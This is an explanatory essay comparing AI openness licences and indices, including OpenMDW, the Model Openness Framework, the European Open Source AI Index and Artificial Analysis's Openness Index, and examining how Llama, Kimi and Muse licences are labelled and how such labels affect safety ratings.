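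Vincent Caldeira of the software company Red Hat sets out the terms of the OpenMDW licence in *Simplifying AI Model Licensing with OpenMDW* (2025). Users may do what they like with the materials if they keep the licence text and the notices of copyright and origin. The licence places no conditions on the model's output, but it ends the rights of users who bring certain patent lawsuits. It grants permission under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law together, so users don't need to know which of these laws, if any, protects a model's weights.

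In *OpenMDW license*, a thread on an Open Source Initiative mailing list, one participant questioned the need for OpenMDW and suggested that a guide to using existing permissive licences would have been enough. Developers have started to adopt the licence. The Linux Foundation (2026) released version 1.1 on 28 May and announced that NVIDIA would use it for future releases in four model families, including its Nemotron language models. Arcee AI's *Trinity is moving to OpenMDW-1.1* announced the same change for all the company's Trinity models. The Linux Foundation has also asked the Open Source Initiative to approve the licence, in Dolan's *For Approval*.

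OpenMDW addresses only the openness half of the framework. Caldeira points out that it doesn't require a developer to include any particular component, so a company could release only the weights and still comply fully with the licence. Missing components are still very common. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* describes a May 2026 survey of 68 models by Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk, in which none of the 40 models that weren't closed qualified as open source AI. A company that releases only weights under OpenMDW can truthfully advertise an open licence, but readers may assume that it has released much more.

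### Does a complete release make a model safer?

*The Model Openness Framework* presents improved safety as one benefit of openness, because outsiders can audit a model when they have its components. It also puts AI safety and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) outside its scope, and acknowledges that its classes don't account for what a model can do. These positions are compatible only if someone carries out the audits.

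Two of the required documents, the model card and the evaluation results, could contain safety information. Under the specification, the model card "should" cover risks and mitigations, so this is only a recommendation. The evaluation results must be detailed and include benchmark scores, but the tests can measure "any factor", so scores in mathematics and programming would be enough.

The tool doesn't measure quality either. In his slides for the talk, also titled *MOT*, Le Hors (2026) defines completeness as thorough, well-documented information that people can use without further resources. But the tool first checks only whether the release includes a component, so a two-paragraph model card counts the same as a fifty-page one.

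A dangerous model could reach Class I. Suppose a developer trained a model to break into computer systems, then published the weights, code, data, checkpoints and a paper reporting how many systems the model had broken into. The paper would help satisfy the evaluation requirement. The rules wouldn't require the developer to test safeguards or consider whether to release the model, and they don't allow the licence to forbid criminal use.

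Some of the rules could also discourage safety testing. A developer that writes its own benchmark must publish the whole test so that others can validate the results. This is good practice for most subjects, but a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may contain questions and answers that are dangerous in themselves. A developer that ran its own test of this kind would have to publish it or break the rule, and could avoid the problem by not testing at all. The specification lets developers disguise sample outputs in sensitive domains, but not benchmarks.

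Class I could also undermine the filtering of training data, because the specification recommends that developers supply their data from both before and after processing. If a developer had removed dangerous biology papers, anyone could compare the two versions and recover the papers. Developers can decline to supply both, since this is only a recommendation.

The case for completeness is stronger for checking a developer's claims. With a Class II release, outsiders can rerun the published tests, including any safety tests, and look for flaws in how the developer scored them. With Class I, they can also search the training data for private information or trace a bias to its source. Class III allows much less checking, and "The Model Openness Framework" acknowledges that it isn't transparent enough to confirm all the developer's claims. A safety rater should therefore treat the documents in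 a Class III release as the developer's own account.

Audits of a Class I model come after its weights are public. If the developer published the evaluation code, test results and safety methods first, outsiders might find problems while the developer could still act on them. Casper and colleagues favour more openness of this kind, but it doesn't qualify a model for any class in the framework, because every class requires the final weights. The same working group has a separate Responsible Generative AI Framework, which lists "Robust, Reliable & Safe" among its nine principles, but a model's openness class doesn't depend on that framework.

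## Two indices that grade openness by points

The Model Openness Framework sorts models into classes instead of calculating an index, but two other ratings add up points. Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands founded the European Open Source AI Index, which rates each system on 14 dimensions. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models for people choosing between them, awards up to 18 points and converts the total to a score out of 100.

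Scoring by points can distinguish between models that a pass-or-fail threshold would group together. BLOOM's restrictive licence keeps it from meeting the Open Source AI Definition or qualifying for any of the framework's classes. But BLOOMZ, an instruction-following version of BLOOM, ranks third in the European index, where the licence is only one of 14 dimensions.

### The 14 dimensions of the European index

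The scoring method comes from a survey of systems that developers called open. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, judge every dimension as open, partial or closed, and award 1, 0.5 or 0 points. The current index groups the dimensions like this:

| Group | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Availability | Base model data; end-user model data; base model weights; end-user model weights; training code |
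| Documentation | Code documentation; hardware architecture; preprint; peer-reviewed paper; model card; datasheet |
| Access | Installable package; API; licences |

The end-user model is the post-trained version that people talk to. A datasheet is a structured description of a dataset, and a preprint is a research paper that its authors post without peer review. To earn a full point for licences, a developer must put the whole project, including the data and the training code, under licences approved by the Open Source Initiative.

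Liesenfeld and Dingemanse demonstrate the method on BLOOMZ and Llama 2, which were both advertised as open source by their developers. BigScience published the code for training, fine-tuning and running BLOOMZ, while Meta shared only scripts for running Llama 2. BigScience also documented its training data in detail and named the prompt collection it used for fine-tuning. Meta described its pre-training data as a new mix from public sources and did not release its fine-tuning data, more than a million human comparisons of answers. Anyone could download BLOOMZ's weights, but Meta required a consent form for Llama 2's.

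Liesenfeld and Dingemanse count all 14 dimensions equally for simplicity. Publishing both sets of weights therefore earns two points, and a preprint and a peer-reviewed paper together also earn two. This suits academic projects, whose researchers publish papers anyway. A developer can also gain several points by documenting a model well while withholding its data. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse accept that other weightings may be better for some purposes, such as counting training data more heavily when someone needs to know exactly what a model learned from.

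### How the index gathers evidence

Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) launched the European index in February 2025 as the successor to Opening Up ChatGPT, a table of models they had kept since July 2023. Their announcement mentions 15 features, but the index's model pages define 14.

The European Open Source AI Index keeps a file for each system in a public database. Every judgement in the file consists of a class (open, partial or closed), a link to the evidence and a note explaining the reasoning. According to the index's *Contribution Guidelines*, anyone can propose a new model through GitHub and submit the entry for it. Radboud University's *Current resources* describes the index's maintainers as a small team of academics and community members.

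The European index's links are an advantage over the Model Openness Tool, whose public list depends on what submitters enter on a form. Someone who doubts a judgement can follow the link and argue about the document. But a link only shows what a developer has published, and the small team behind the index has to keep up with many releases.

Training data is the hardest dimension to judge. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse call their own assessment of it "relatively superficial". Even the developers of the most open models they surveyed often described their data without sharing it directly, and gave few details of how they had processed it. Outsiders also struggle to work out what went into a model because datasets are very large and developers combine and edit them so much. An "open" mark for data is therefore less certain than one for weights, which anyone can check by downloading them.

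### What the 2024 survey found

The survey covered 46 systems, of which 40 generate text and six generate images. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse added OpenAI's ChatGPT and DALL-E as closed systems for comparison. They looked for systems that developers called open, so the results show how accurate those claims are, not how common open-washing is among AI developers generally.

OLMo Instruct, BLOOMZ and LLM360's AmberChat ranked highest among the text generators, with most of their data, code and documentation available. Roughly the bottom third offered little besides weights, and some of these were barely more open than ChatGPT. Meta, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere were all in the lower ranks. Many smaller developers who had built on Meta's or Mistral's models also ranked low, because they couldn't disclose training data they had never seen.

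Most developers in the bottom half described their data only in very general terms. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse think the developers did this to avoid legal scrutiny. This is plausible, since detailed disclosure could help copyright holders sue, but the survey recorded what was missing and couldn't establish why.

The survey also describes what Liesenfeld and Dingemanse call "release by blogpost". A company announces an "open source" model in a blog post, with a table of benchmark scores like those in scientific papers. The post is not peer reviewed, and the company can choose comparisons that flatter its model. News outlets then repeat the label, as *Wired* and *Fortune* did in headlines about Llama 3. The survey found that peer-reviewed papers had almost disappeared and that technical reports focused on performance at the expense of training data.

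Image generators were mostly closed. Stable Diffusion was the exception, and its open training data had allowed outside researchers to find pornography, misogyny and harmful stereotypes in the dataset. This is some of the best evidence that openness benefits safety, but the benefit came from access to the data, because downloadable weights alone would not have let researchers inspect the images.

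For image generators, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse changed some dimensions to cover watermarks, which help people trace synthetic images, and filters that block unwanted prompts. Developers score well if they document these measures and lose points if they don't reveal whether they use them. Even where the survey touches on safety, it measures disclosure, so a developer could presumably earn the point by stating clearly that its model has no filter.

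The choice of summary measure can greatly change the result. Almost half of the text generators would look open if a rater counted only downloadable weights, but only a handful would if the rater counted only openness about instruction-tuning, the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse predicted that companies would lobby to have the easiest dimensions weighted most heavily, and described their own comparison of scoring methods as partly "a manual for lobbyists".

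### Lumo: an open app around undisclosed parts

Proton, a European company known for private email, released an AI assistant called Lumo in July 2025. It advertised Lumo's code as fully open source, so that anyone could verify it was private and secure. Dingemanse (2025) reviewed Lumo that August and called it the least open "open" assistant the index had ever added. Proton had not disclosed which models Lumo used, and Dingemanse found no weights, training data or architecture to examine.

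Proton replied that Lumo "isn't a model" but a service that uses open models. Its privacy policy listed Mistral's Nemo and Mistral Small 3, OpenHands 32B (a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen), and OLMo 2 32B. Dingemanse was not persuaded. He could find open code only for Lumo's mobile and web apps. Proton had not published the system prompt (the assistant's standing instructions) or the method for choosing which model answers each question. Users therefore couldn't tell whether an answer came from OLMo or from a much less open model.

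Proton is right that the index's dimensions fit a single model better than a service that switches between several. Dingemanse conceded that Lumo might not be unified enough to belong in the index. But this doesn't make Proton's original claim true, because people can inspect the app on their phones but can't use its code to check what happens to a question on Proton's servers. Lumo was still last in the index a year later.

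### Mistral 3: an accurate label and missing data

The French developer Mistral released its Mistral 3 models on 2 December 2025. The largest, Mistral Large 3, has 675 billion parameters. The European Open Source AI Index titled its review "A Heavyweight Model, Lightweight on Openness". The review says the models meet a need for powerful European models and help organisations keep their data local, but set no new standard for openness.

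The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry explains the low mark. Mistral published the weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence but provided no information about the pre-training or fine-tuning data. Mistral AI wrote in its announcement, *Mistral 3*, that AI's future should be built on "transparency, accessibility, and collective progress". The release meets the goal of accessibility much better than the goal of transparency.

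Mistral accurately labeled the model "open-weight". Dingemanse reports that the index's maintainers had previously got developers such as Mistral to use this more precise term instead of "open source". This is only his account, but it suggests that public scoring can correct a label even when it doesn't persuade a company to release more. The low ranks don't distinguish Proton, which made a claim about its Lumo assistant that the evidence didn't support, from Mistral, which described the type of release correctly but withheld the data.

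### The current ranking

The index's ranking of 27 August 2026 contains 123 systems, mostly language models. These are some of their places:

| Place | System | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | YuLan-Mini | Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence |
| 2 | Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative |
| 3 | BLOOMZ | BigScience |
| 4 | OLMo | Allen Institute for AI |
| 61 | gpt-oss | OpenAI |
| 66 | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek |
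| 86 | Llama 4 | Meta |
| 96 | Mistral Large 3 | Mistral |
| 112 | Llama 3.3 | Meta |
| 123 | Lumo | Proton |

A system's exact place in the list can be misleading. The 12 systems in places 90 to 101, including Mistral Large 3, are in reverse alphabetical order, so they probably have the same score. The list also includes old models, such as Mistral Large 3. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) page now directs users to Mistral Large 4 and lists 31 October 2026 as the earlier model's deprecation date.

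Developers get credit in the ranking for open work they do on top of someone else's model. The Allen Institute built Tülu on Meta's Llama 3.1. Tülu ranks 33rd, well above Llama 3.1 at 89th but far below the institute's own OLMo.

### The Artificial Analysis Openness Index

Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its Openness Index on 1 December 2025. The company argued that calling models open or closed according to whether people can get the weights leaves out licences, data and methods. Its specification divides openness into six parts and gives each a score from 0 to 3:

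| Part | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: access | Closed, no public API | API hides some output | API shows all output | Weights available to download |
| Weights: licence | Closed weights or no commercial use | Commercial use with attribution | No attribution, but other limits possible | No meaningful limits |
| Data: access | Little or no disclosure | Some sources described | All sources described, substantial data shared | All data shared |
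| Data: licence | No commercial use or no substantial data | Commercial use with attribution | No attribution required | No meaningful limits |
| Method: disclosure | Little or none | Basic architecture | Some technical details | All key technical details |
| Method: code | None | Tools named and openly available | Full training code or guide | Full code or guide, commercial use allowed |

Assessors score pre-training and post-training data separately, then average the two. Magistral Small 1.2, another Mistral model, gets 0 for access to its pre-training data and 1 for its post-training data, so it averages 0.5. For pre-training data, "substantial" means more than a trillion tokens (units of text).

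The three pairs of scores add up to at most 18 points, and the company multiplies the total by 100/18, so each point adds about 5.6 to the final score. Model weights account for a third of the score, and data and methods for the rest. Model weights count for much less in the European index, where they account for two of 14 points under the 2024 scoring.

Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* adds two rules. A model built on another company's model may lose points for what that company withheld. For an updated model, only disclosures about the new version count, unless the developer declares which parts stayed the same, so a developer can lose points by updating a model without updating its paper. The second rule may explain why Artificial Analysis gives GLM-4.5, from the Chinese developer Z AI, full marks for disclosing its method but gives GLM-4.6, from the same developer, only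 1.

### Working out the scores

The following sums use the levels in the specification. An asterisk marks a level that the specification doesn't give and that has to be estimated:

| Model | Weights: access | Weights: licence | Data: access | Data: licence | Method: disclosure | Method: code | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 16 | 89 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 67 |
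| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0* | 7 | 39 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1* | 0* | 7 | 39 |
| GPT-5 nano | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

OLMo 3 loses points only because its data licence requires attribution. Its points add up to the published score of 89, the highest on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in early December 2026. Apertus and the Institute of Foundation Models' K2-V2 have the same score.

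The conversion also works for NVIDIA's **Nemotron Nano 9B v2**, whose 12 points give its published score of 67. NVIDIA described all its data sources but shared only part of the data.

Llama 3.3 70B gets all 3 points for downloadable weights but only 1 for its licence. It gets 1 because Meta described some of the data in each stage of training, but 0 for the data licence because Meta released none of that data. The total of 39 assumes that the model also gets 0 for training code. It would be 44 if Artificial Analysis gave a point for naming openly available tools.

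gpt-oss-120b gets all six points for its weights and none for its data. Those six points alone would give it a score of 33. According to the launch article, OpenAI disclosed little else, but OpenAI's model card describes the architecture, which matches the first level for disclosure. The extra point for this raises the score to 39.

**GPT-5 nano** is closed. OpenAI offers it through an API that hides some of the text the model generates while working towards an answer. For this reason, the specification places the closely related GPT-5.1 at level 1. It places GPT-5 at 0 for data and methods. One point converts to a score of 6, which matches GPT-5 nano's published score, the joint lowest on the leaderboard.

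### What the total hides

Llama 3.3 and gpt-oss tie at 39 on these estimates for almost opposite reasons. OpenAI puts hardly any conditions on using gpt-oss but discloses nothing useful about its training data, while Meta discloses more about Llama 3.3's training but restricts its use. As with BLOOM and DeepSeek R1, product builders and researchers would probably rank the two models differently, and the total score doesn't help either group choose.

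The licence levels can also rank restrictions oddly. A licence that requires attribution gets 1, while one that requires no attribution but imposes other limits can get 2. A licence that bans a whole category of use could therefore score higher than one that requires only attribution, even though most users would find the ban more restrictive.

OLMo 3's score has a similar problem. The Allen Institute loses two points because people who reuse its data must give credit. A developer that withheld part of its data, but described all the sources and shared a substantial amount, would lose only one point for access. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL does this and scores 83, just six points below OLMo 3. Withholding data hinders an audit much more than requiring credit does.

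Closed models also earn points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets two points for access because its API shows all its output, and those alone would give it a score of 11. This is partly reasonable because people can use the model and study its answers, but a developer can withdraw an API at any time. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse mention researchers who could no longer repeat their work after OpenAI retired the davinci models they had relied on. They conclude that free availability isn't the same as openness, although their index also awards a point for an API.

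A middling or high score doesn't guarantee that anyone can download the model. A developer could keep the weights private but offer a full API and publish all its data, methods and code under free licences. The model would get 2 points for the weights and 12 for everything else, for a score of 78, well above that of gpt-oss, whose weights are public. No current developer seems likely to do this.

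Artificial Analysis also publishes the sub-scores, which solve many of the problems. But the company doesn't follow its own distinctions when it labels models. Its *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* treats any model with downloadable weights as "open source", including Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. A visitor who reads only the heading would assume that every model listed is open source, contrary to what the Openness Index is supposed to teach.

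### Two verdicts on Llama 3.3

The two indices differ on how much Meta has disclosed about Llama 3.3's training data. The European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 3.3* entry describes the data for both stages of training as "nowhere disclosed or documented". It quotes the model card's only description of the pre-training data, "a new mix of publicly available online data". Artificial Analysis gives the same model a point for each stage. Its first level is for developers who disclose details such as the specific types of source, how they filtered the data and how much of each type they used.

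The phrase in the model card doesn't contain details like these. Artificial Analysis may have counted Meta's longer paper about the earlier Llama 3 models, which gets limited credit in the European entry because it covers only the base Llama 3 model. Counting it would be reasonable if Meta had confirmed that the data stayed the same, as the rule for updated models requires. The European entry includes a note explaining its verdict, which makes the verdict easier to challenge, while the Artificial Analysis specification gives only the level.

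Artificial Analysis places Llama 3.3 level with gpt-oss, but the European Open Source AI Index ranks it 51 places lower. The European index's *GPT OSS* entry records that the weights are freely available under Apache 2.0 and describes the model card as detailed. For Llama 3.3, the index's maintainers found no page offering the base model's weights, and noted that people must accept Meta's licence before they can inspect the end-user version. Artificial Analysis counts both models' weights as fully accessible and accounts for Meta's terms in the licence score. Its *Llama 3.3 Instruct 70B* page lists commercial use as allowed with restrictions.

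The indices agree much more about the most open models. OLMo and Apertus are near the top of both, because a developer that releases almost everything scores well under almost any weighting. The choice of index matters most for partial releases, which include nearly all the best-known open-weight models.

### Putting an openness score into a safety rating

Artificial Analysis said at launch that its index measures openness "without presuming an 'optimal' score". It acknowledged that safety and competition could be reasons to withhold information, and that some data may be suitable for training but not for publication. The charts are less neutral, as one plots availability against transparency and labels part of the area the "most attractive quadrant", presumably the corner where both are high.

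A safety rater that adds an openness score to its rating has to decide whether more openness is good or bad. Suppose a rater made the Openness Index worth a tenth of a safety score, with higher openness counting in the developer's favour. On the estimates above, gpt-oss would gain about three points more than GPT-5 nano. Five of the six raw points between them come from the downloadable weights and their licence. OpenAI would get those five points for a release it cannot reverse, and none for having tested how an attacker might modify the model.

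If the rater counted openness against the developer instead, OLMo 3 would lose almost nine points and Llama 3.3 about four. Most of OLMo 3's extra penalty would be for publishing training data, methods and code that outsiders can use to look for problems, and Meta could raise its safety score by deleting its technical documentation.

A rater would do better to use the sub-scores separately. Full access to the weights could prompt the rater to ask what the developer tested before release. Disclosure of the method could count as a small positive, since other researchers can learn from it. Data is harder to judge. The audits of Stable Diffusion's data are a good reason to reward access, but Liesenfeld and Dingemanse say that some datasets, such as those that may contain child sexual abuse material, should be assessed behind closed doors. They still expect full disclosure from organisations that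 release finished products, and regard most appeals to safety as excuses for secrecy.

In *Weighting Openness Criteria Across Different AI Domains*, a guide on the European index's website, Kalra (2025) recognises that the right weighting depends on the user. Kalra says that full public openness could invite exploitation of security-critical systems, and recommends controlled internal transparency for them. Both indices rely on public information, so neither would reward this or give a developer points for granting a regulator or outside evaluator confidential access to a model. Kalra nevertheless concludes that complete openness is best for all the fields the guide discusses, which is hard to reconcile with the advice on security.

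Even separate sub-scores don't measure how capable a model is. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 shares the top openness score of 89. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, scores lower on openness but leads Artificial Analysis' comparison of large downloadable models on general capability. A rater who used the openness score to measure risk would rate the small OLMo as riskier, although someone planning a cyberattack would almost certainly prefer Kimi.

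## Llama and Kimi: restricted licences described as open source

Artificial Analysis lists Kimi K3.1 Pro among its "open source" models, but its developer, Moonshot AI, calls it an "open-weight model" in the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Meta itself mislabelled Llama. Its chief executive promoted the models as open source, although their licence excluded Meta's largest competitors and, by Llama 4, developers based in the European Union.

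### What the Llama licence allows and forbids

Mark Zuckerberg announced Llama 2 in July 2023, claiming that "open source drives innovation". Fortune (2023) pointed out a little-noticed clause in the licence. Any organisation with more than 700 million monthly active users in the month before the release had to request a separate licence from Meta. Fortune saw this as a way to lock out rivals.

Meta kept the clause for Llama 4 and prints the full licence on the model's download page, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025). Meta can refuse a licence request at its "sole discretion". It counts users only at the release date, so a company that passes 700 million later keeps its rights to that version. The clause therefore affects a few existing, very large technology companies, whatever they plan to do with the model.

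Most other people may use, copy, modify and redistribute Llama 4 for free, on these conditions:

- Anyone who distributes the model, or a product containing it, must include the licence and prominently display "Built with Llama".
- Anyone who uses Llama or its output to train another model, and then distributes that model, must start its name with "Llama".
- Anyone who sues over a claim that Llama infringes their intellectual property loses their licence.
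- All users must follow Meta's acceptable-use policy.

The naming rule replaced a stricter one. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences restricted using the models' output to train any other AI model. Meta has allowed such training, with attribution, since Llama 3.1.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* bans many uses, including terrorism, child exploitation, malware, weapons development, military work, fraud and disinformation. Some of the bans also cover ordinary businesses. In one of Meta's examples, an electric company may not use Llama to help manage a city's grid, because the policy forbids using the model to operate critical infrastructure.

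The policy's final clause withholds the licence for Llama 4's multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from individuals and companies based in the EU. Both models Meta launched in the series are multimodal. People in the EU may still use products that contain Llama, and companies based elsewhere may sell those products there. An EU resident who works for an American company can use the models at work but not for a personal project.

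This clause is in an acceptable-use policy but has little to do with misuse. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* reported that Meta blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" for its decision to withhold an earlier multimodal Llama from the EU.

### How Meta's label and release policy changed

Meta's technical and legal pages were more careful than its announcements. In the Llama 4 model card, Meta calls the licence a "custom commercial license". Its FAQ answers the question "Are Llama models open source?" without a yes or no, describing instead a "bespoke commercial license" that Meta says balances open access with protections against misuse. In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, one post urged the open source community to call out Meta's "open washing", and another suggested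 enforcing the Initiative's trademark.

Meta then started to keep its best models private. In July 2025 Zuckerberg signalled that the company wouldn't release all of its most advanced work (Bellan, 2025, *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*). The next April it launched Muse Spark without publishing the weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described this as a break from "the open source Llama model family", so even a specialist technology site was still calling Llama open source nearly three years after the Llama 2 announcement.

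In August 2026 Meta resumed publishing model weights with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed the licence as "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". On the day of the release, Zuckerberg published an essay that mentions open source at least 16 times, according to *Zuckerberg AI* in Jewish World Review.

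Glimmer has an open source licence, but the release as a whole is not open source. *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) quotes OpenUK's Amanda Brock making this distinction. She said Meta had dropped the commercial restrictions but released only the weights, without the training data or code. Glimmer therefore falls short of the Open Source AI Definition because of what Meta left out, not because of its licence.

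In October, Meta published a much larger model, Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) accurately calls it "open-weight" in the title, although the model's name still includes "Open". The new Muse Model License has "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model for free, so presumably some must pay or ask permission. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta still keeps its stronger Muse Wonder model proprietary, citing security and performance.

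### Kimi: from a credit line to a hosting restriction

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under what it called a "modified MIT" licence, which adds one condition to the standard MIT text. A company that uses the model in a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display "Kimi K2" in that product. Moonshot used the same condition for Kimi K2.5 in January 2026.

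Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 under much stricter terms. The licence keeps the display rule and adds one for companies that run a "Model as a Service" business, meaning they let customers send requests to a language model or fine-tune it. If such a company and its affiliates together earn more than $20 million over any 12 months, the company must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

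The $20 million threshold counts all of the company's revenue, not just what it earns from K3. Interconnected, a blog about technology in the United States and China, called the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models already exceeds it. A large cloud company would also need an agreement to put K3 in its own shopping assistant, because it already runs a hosting business. Companies of any size may use K3 internally, or through Moonshot and its certified partners, without an agreement.

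| Model | Who needs separate permission | Required credit | Banned uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Companies with over 700 million users at release; developers based in the EU get no rights to the multimodal models | "Built with Llama", plus "Llama" in the names of derived models | A long list |
| Kimi K2 | Nobody | "Kimi K2" in very large commercial products | None |
| Kimi K3 | Model-hosting companies with over $20 million in annual revenue | "Kimi K3" in very large commercial products | None beyond existing law |
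| Muse Glimmer | Nobody | Standard Apache 2.0 notices | None |

Moonshot stopped calling the licence "modified MIT" when it added the hosting rule. Willison (2026), in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*, credits the company with consistently describing K3 as "open weight" rather than open source. Moonshot's model card for K3 advertises "Open Frontier Weights" and "openly available" frontier intelligence, but it also names the licence.

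Journalists were less careful. VentureBeat called K3 "the largest open source model ever" in the web address of its July article. By October, Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, was using "open weights" for K3.1 Pro on the same site, but expected Moonshot to release it under "an open license", which K3's terms gave reason to doubt.

The phrase "modified MIT" can be misleading on its own. *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, an entry in the licence database ScanCode LicenseDB, classifies the K2 terms as "Permissive". This is roughly accurate for K2, since most users never reach the thresholds. But the French developer Mistral also used "modified MIT" for Devstral 2, a coding model from December 2025, and its modification gives no rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. A rater who saw only the licence names would have no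 reason to score the two differently.

### Four criteria for checking the label

Jasser wrote about Kimi K3 two days before Moonshot published the weights, in response to commentators who were praising it as open source. He proposed calling a model open source only if developers publish all four of these under licences that allow unrestricted use, modification and redistribution:

1. the architecture
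2. the training code
3. the weights
4. the training data

Jasser names OLMo, GPT-NeoX and LLM360's K2 (which has no connection to Kimi K2) among the few models that pass. Kimi K3 fails because Moonshot withholds the training data and pipeline. Jasser expected another "modified MIT" licence and so got the legal terms slightly wrong, but the error doesn't affect his verdict.

The test requires developers to release the training data itself, so it is stricter than the Open Source AI Definition and excludes models trained on data that developers can't legally share. Failing it is also a poor measure of how open a model is. Muse Glimmer and Kimi K3 both fail, even though a cloud company would have to negotiate before selling access to K3 but not to Glimmer.

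Applying the test requires checking the released files as well as the licence. Moonshot's licence defines the "Software" as including "inference and training code", and Llama 4's mentions "training-enabling code". These definitions give users rights to whatever the developer supplies, but they aren't evidence that this includes the complete code that trained the model.

### Models with no known licence

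Llama and Kimi have licences that people can read, but the licences of many other models labelled "open" are unknown. In 2025, Gabriel Toscano, a public policy student at Duke University working with the Open Source Initiative, searched Hugging Face for models with the word "open" in their name or metadata and found 20,069. The licence was "unknown" for 58% of them, Apache 2.0 for 23% and MIT for 5%.

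The 58% figure describes models that matched a search term, not Hugging Face as a whole or every model that claims to be open source. Toscano (2025) acknowledged in a talk on the study (*State of the Source at ATO 2025*) that the search was noisy and picked up models that didn't belong. Toscano also said that nearly 60% of models labelled "open" have no licence. This may overstate the finding, because the study relied on metadata, and a developer can leave the licence field blank and still include a licence among the model's files.

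Unknown licences are much less common among major developers. Toscano separately collected 2,028 models from companies such as Google, Microsoft, Alibaba and Meta. His table lists an unknown licence for 154 of them, or about 8%. Custom licences matter more in this group. None of Meta's 70 models had a standard open source licence at the time.

Toscano also found that large developers generally put their biggest "open" model under a custom licence and use standard licences for smaller or older ones. Mistral later restricted Devstral 2 but put the much smaller Devstral Small 2 under Apache 2.0, and Meta did the same with Muse Spark Open and Muse Glimmer. Most ratings assess a developer's flagship model, so a rater who relies on the company's reputation for openness will probably overestimate how open that model is.

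### How a wrong label distorts a rating

The error usually starts when a rater treats the "open source" label as evidence. Many apparently independent sources can repeat the label, as happened with Muse Glimmer. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) calls the model "open source" in its title, and Fortune (2026) uses the same term. PBS News Hour told viewers that an open-source model is one anyone can download, modify and use however they want, which describes Glimmer's licence fairly well but leaves out the training data and code. A rater looking for confirmation would find three well-known organisations in agreement, without learning that Meta had released only the weights.

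A rater who assumes that a model described as "open source" is fully open may give credit for checks that outsiders can't carry out. Suppose a safety rating reserves 20 points out of 100 for outside scrutiny, with five points each for letting outsiders run the model, read its training code, search its training data and repeat the developer's safety tests. A rater who checked each component of Llama 4 might award only the five points for running the model, while one who relied on the "open source" label would award all 20. Meta would gain 15 points without doing more safety work or disclosing anything new.

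Jasser asked the Kimi app about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, and it refused to answer. When he asked it to build an educational app about major protests in history, the result included nothing from China. He tested the app before the weights were available, so he couldn't tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. People with the weights can now test that. But without the training data, they still can't establish whether Moonshot removed certain events from it, because a model that was never trained on the material and one that was trained to avoid it may give similar answers.

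Calling weights-only releases "open source" can also distort comparisons between groups of developers. In a hypothetical study, one fully open developer gets a transparency score of 80, while two that release only weights get 30 and 25. If the study calls all three "open source", their average is 45. If closed developers average 40, openness will seem to make hardly any difference, even though the fully open developer scored twice the closed average.

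A rater can avoid most of these errors by recording each component and the licence separately. The European Open Source AI Index does this for Llama 4, reporting that the model card is adequate, that there is no datasheet or peer-reviewed paper, and that the Open Source Initiative doesn't recognise the licence. Someone with a different view of openness could use those findings to reach their own verdict.

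### Restrictions as a safety measure

Meta says its restrictions "help ensure that the models are used responsibly". If so, a safety rater might reward the same acceptable-use policy that lowers Llama's openness score. Banning the use of a model to write malware, for example, makes the model less free but perhaps slightly safer.

But the credit should depend on what a clause restricts. The 700-million-user rule protects Meta from competitors, and the EU exclusion protects it from regulators. Moonshot's hosting rule protects its revenue, and its licence requires users to obey the law but doesn't list any banned uses. A rating that gave a point for "use restrictions" would credit Moonshot for K3 but not Meta for Muse Glimmer, although neither licence bans any harmful use that the law allows.

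Some bans might make safety research harder. Llama 4's policy forbids any action to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". Read literally, this covers a researcher who fine-tunes the model to test how easily its safeguards can be removed. Meta invites researchers whose work the policy prohibits to email the company, and says it considers requests case by case. Outside testers may therefore need Meta's permission to test its safeguards.

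### Can developers enforce the terms once weights are public?

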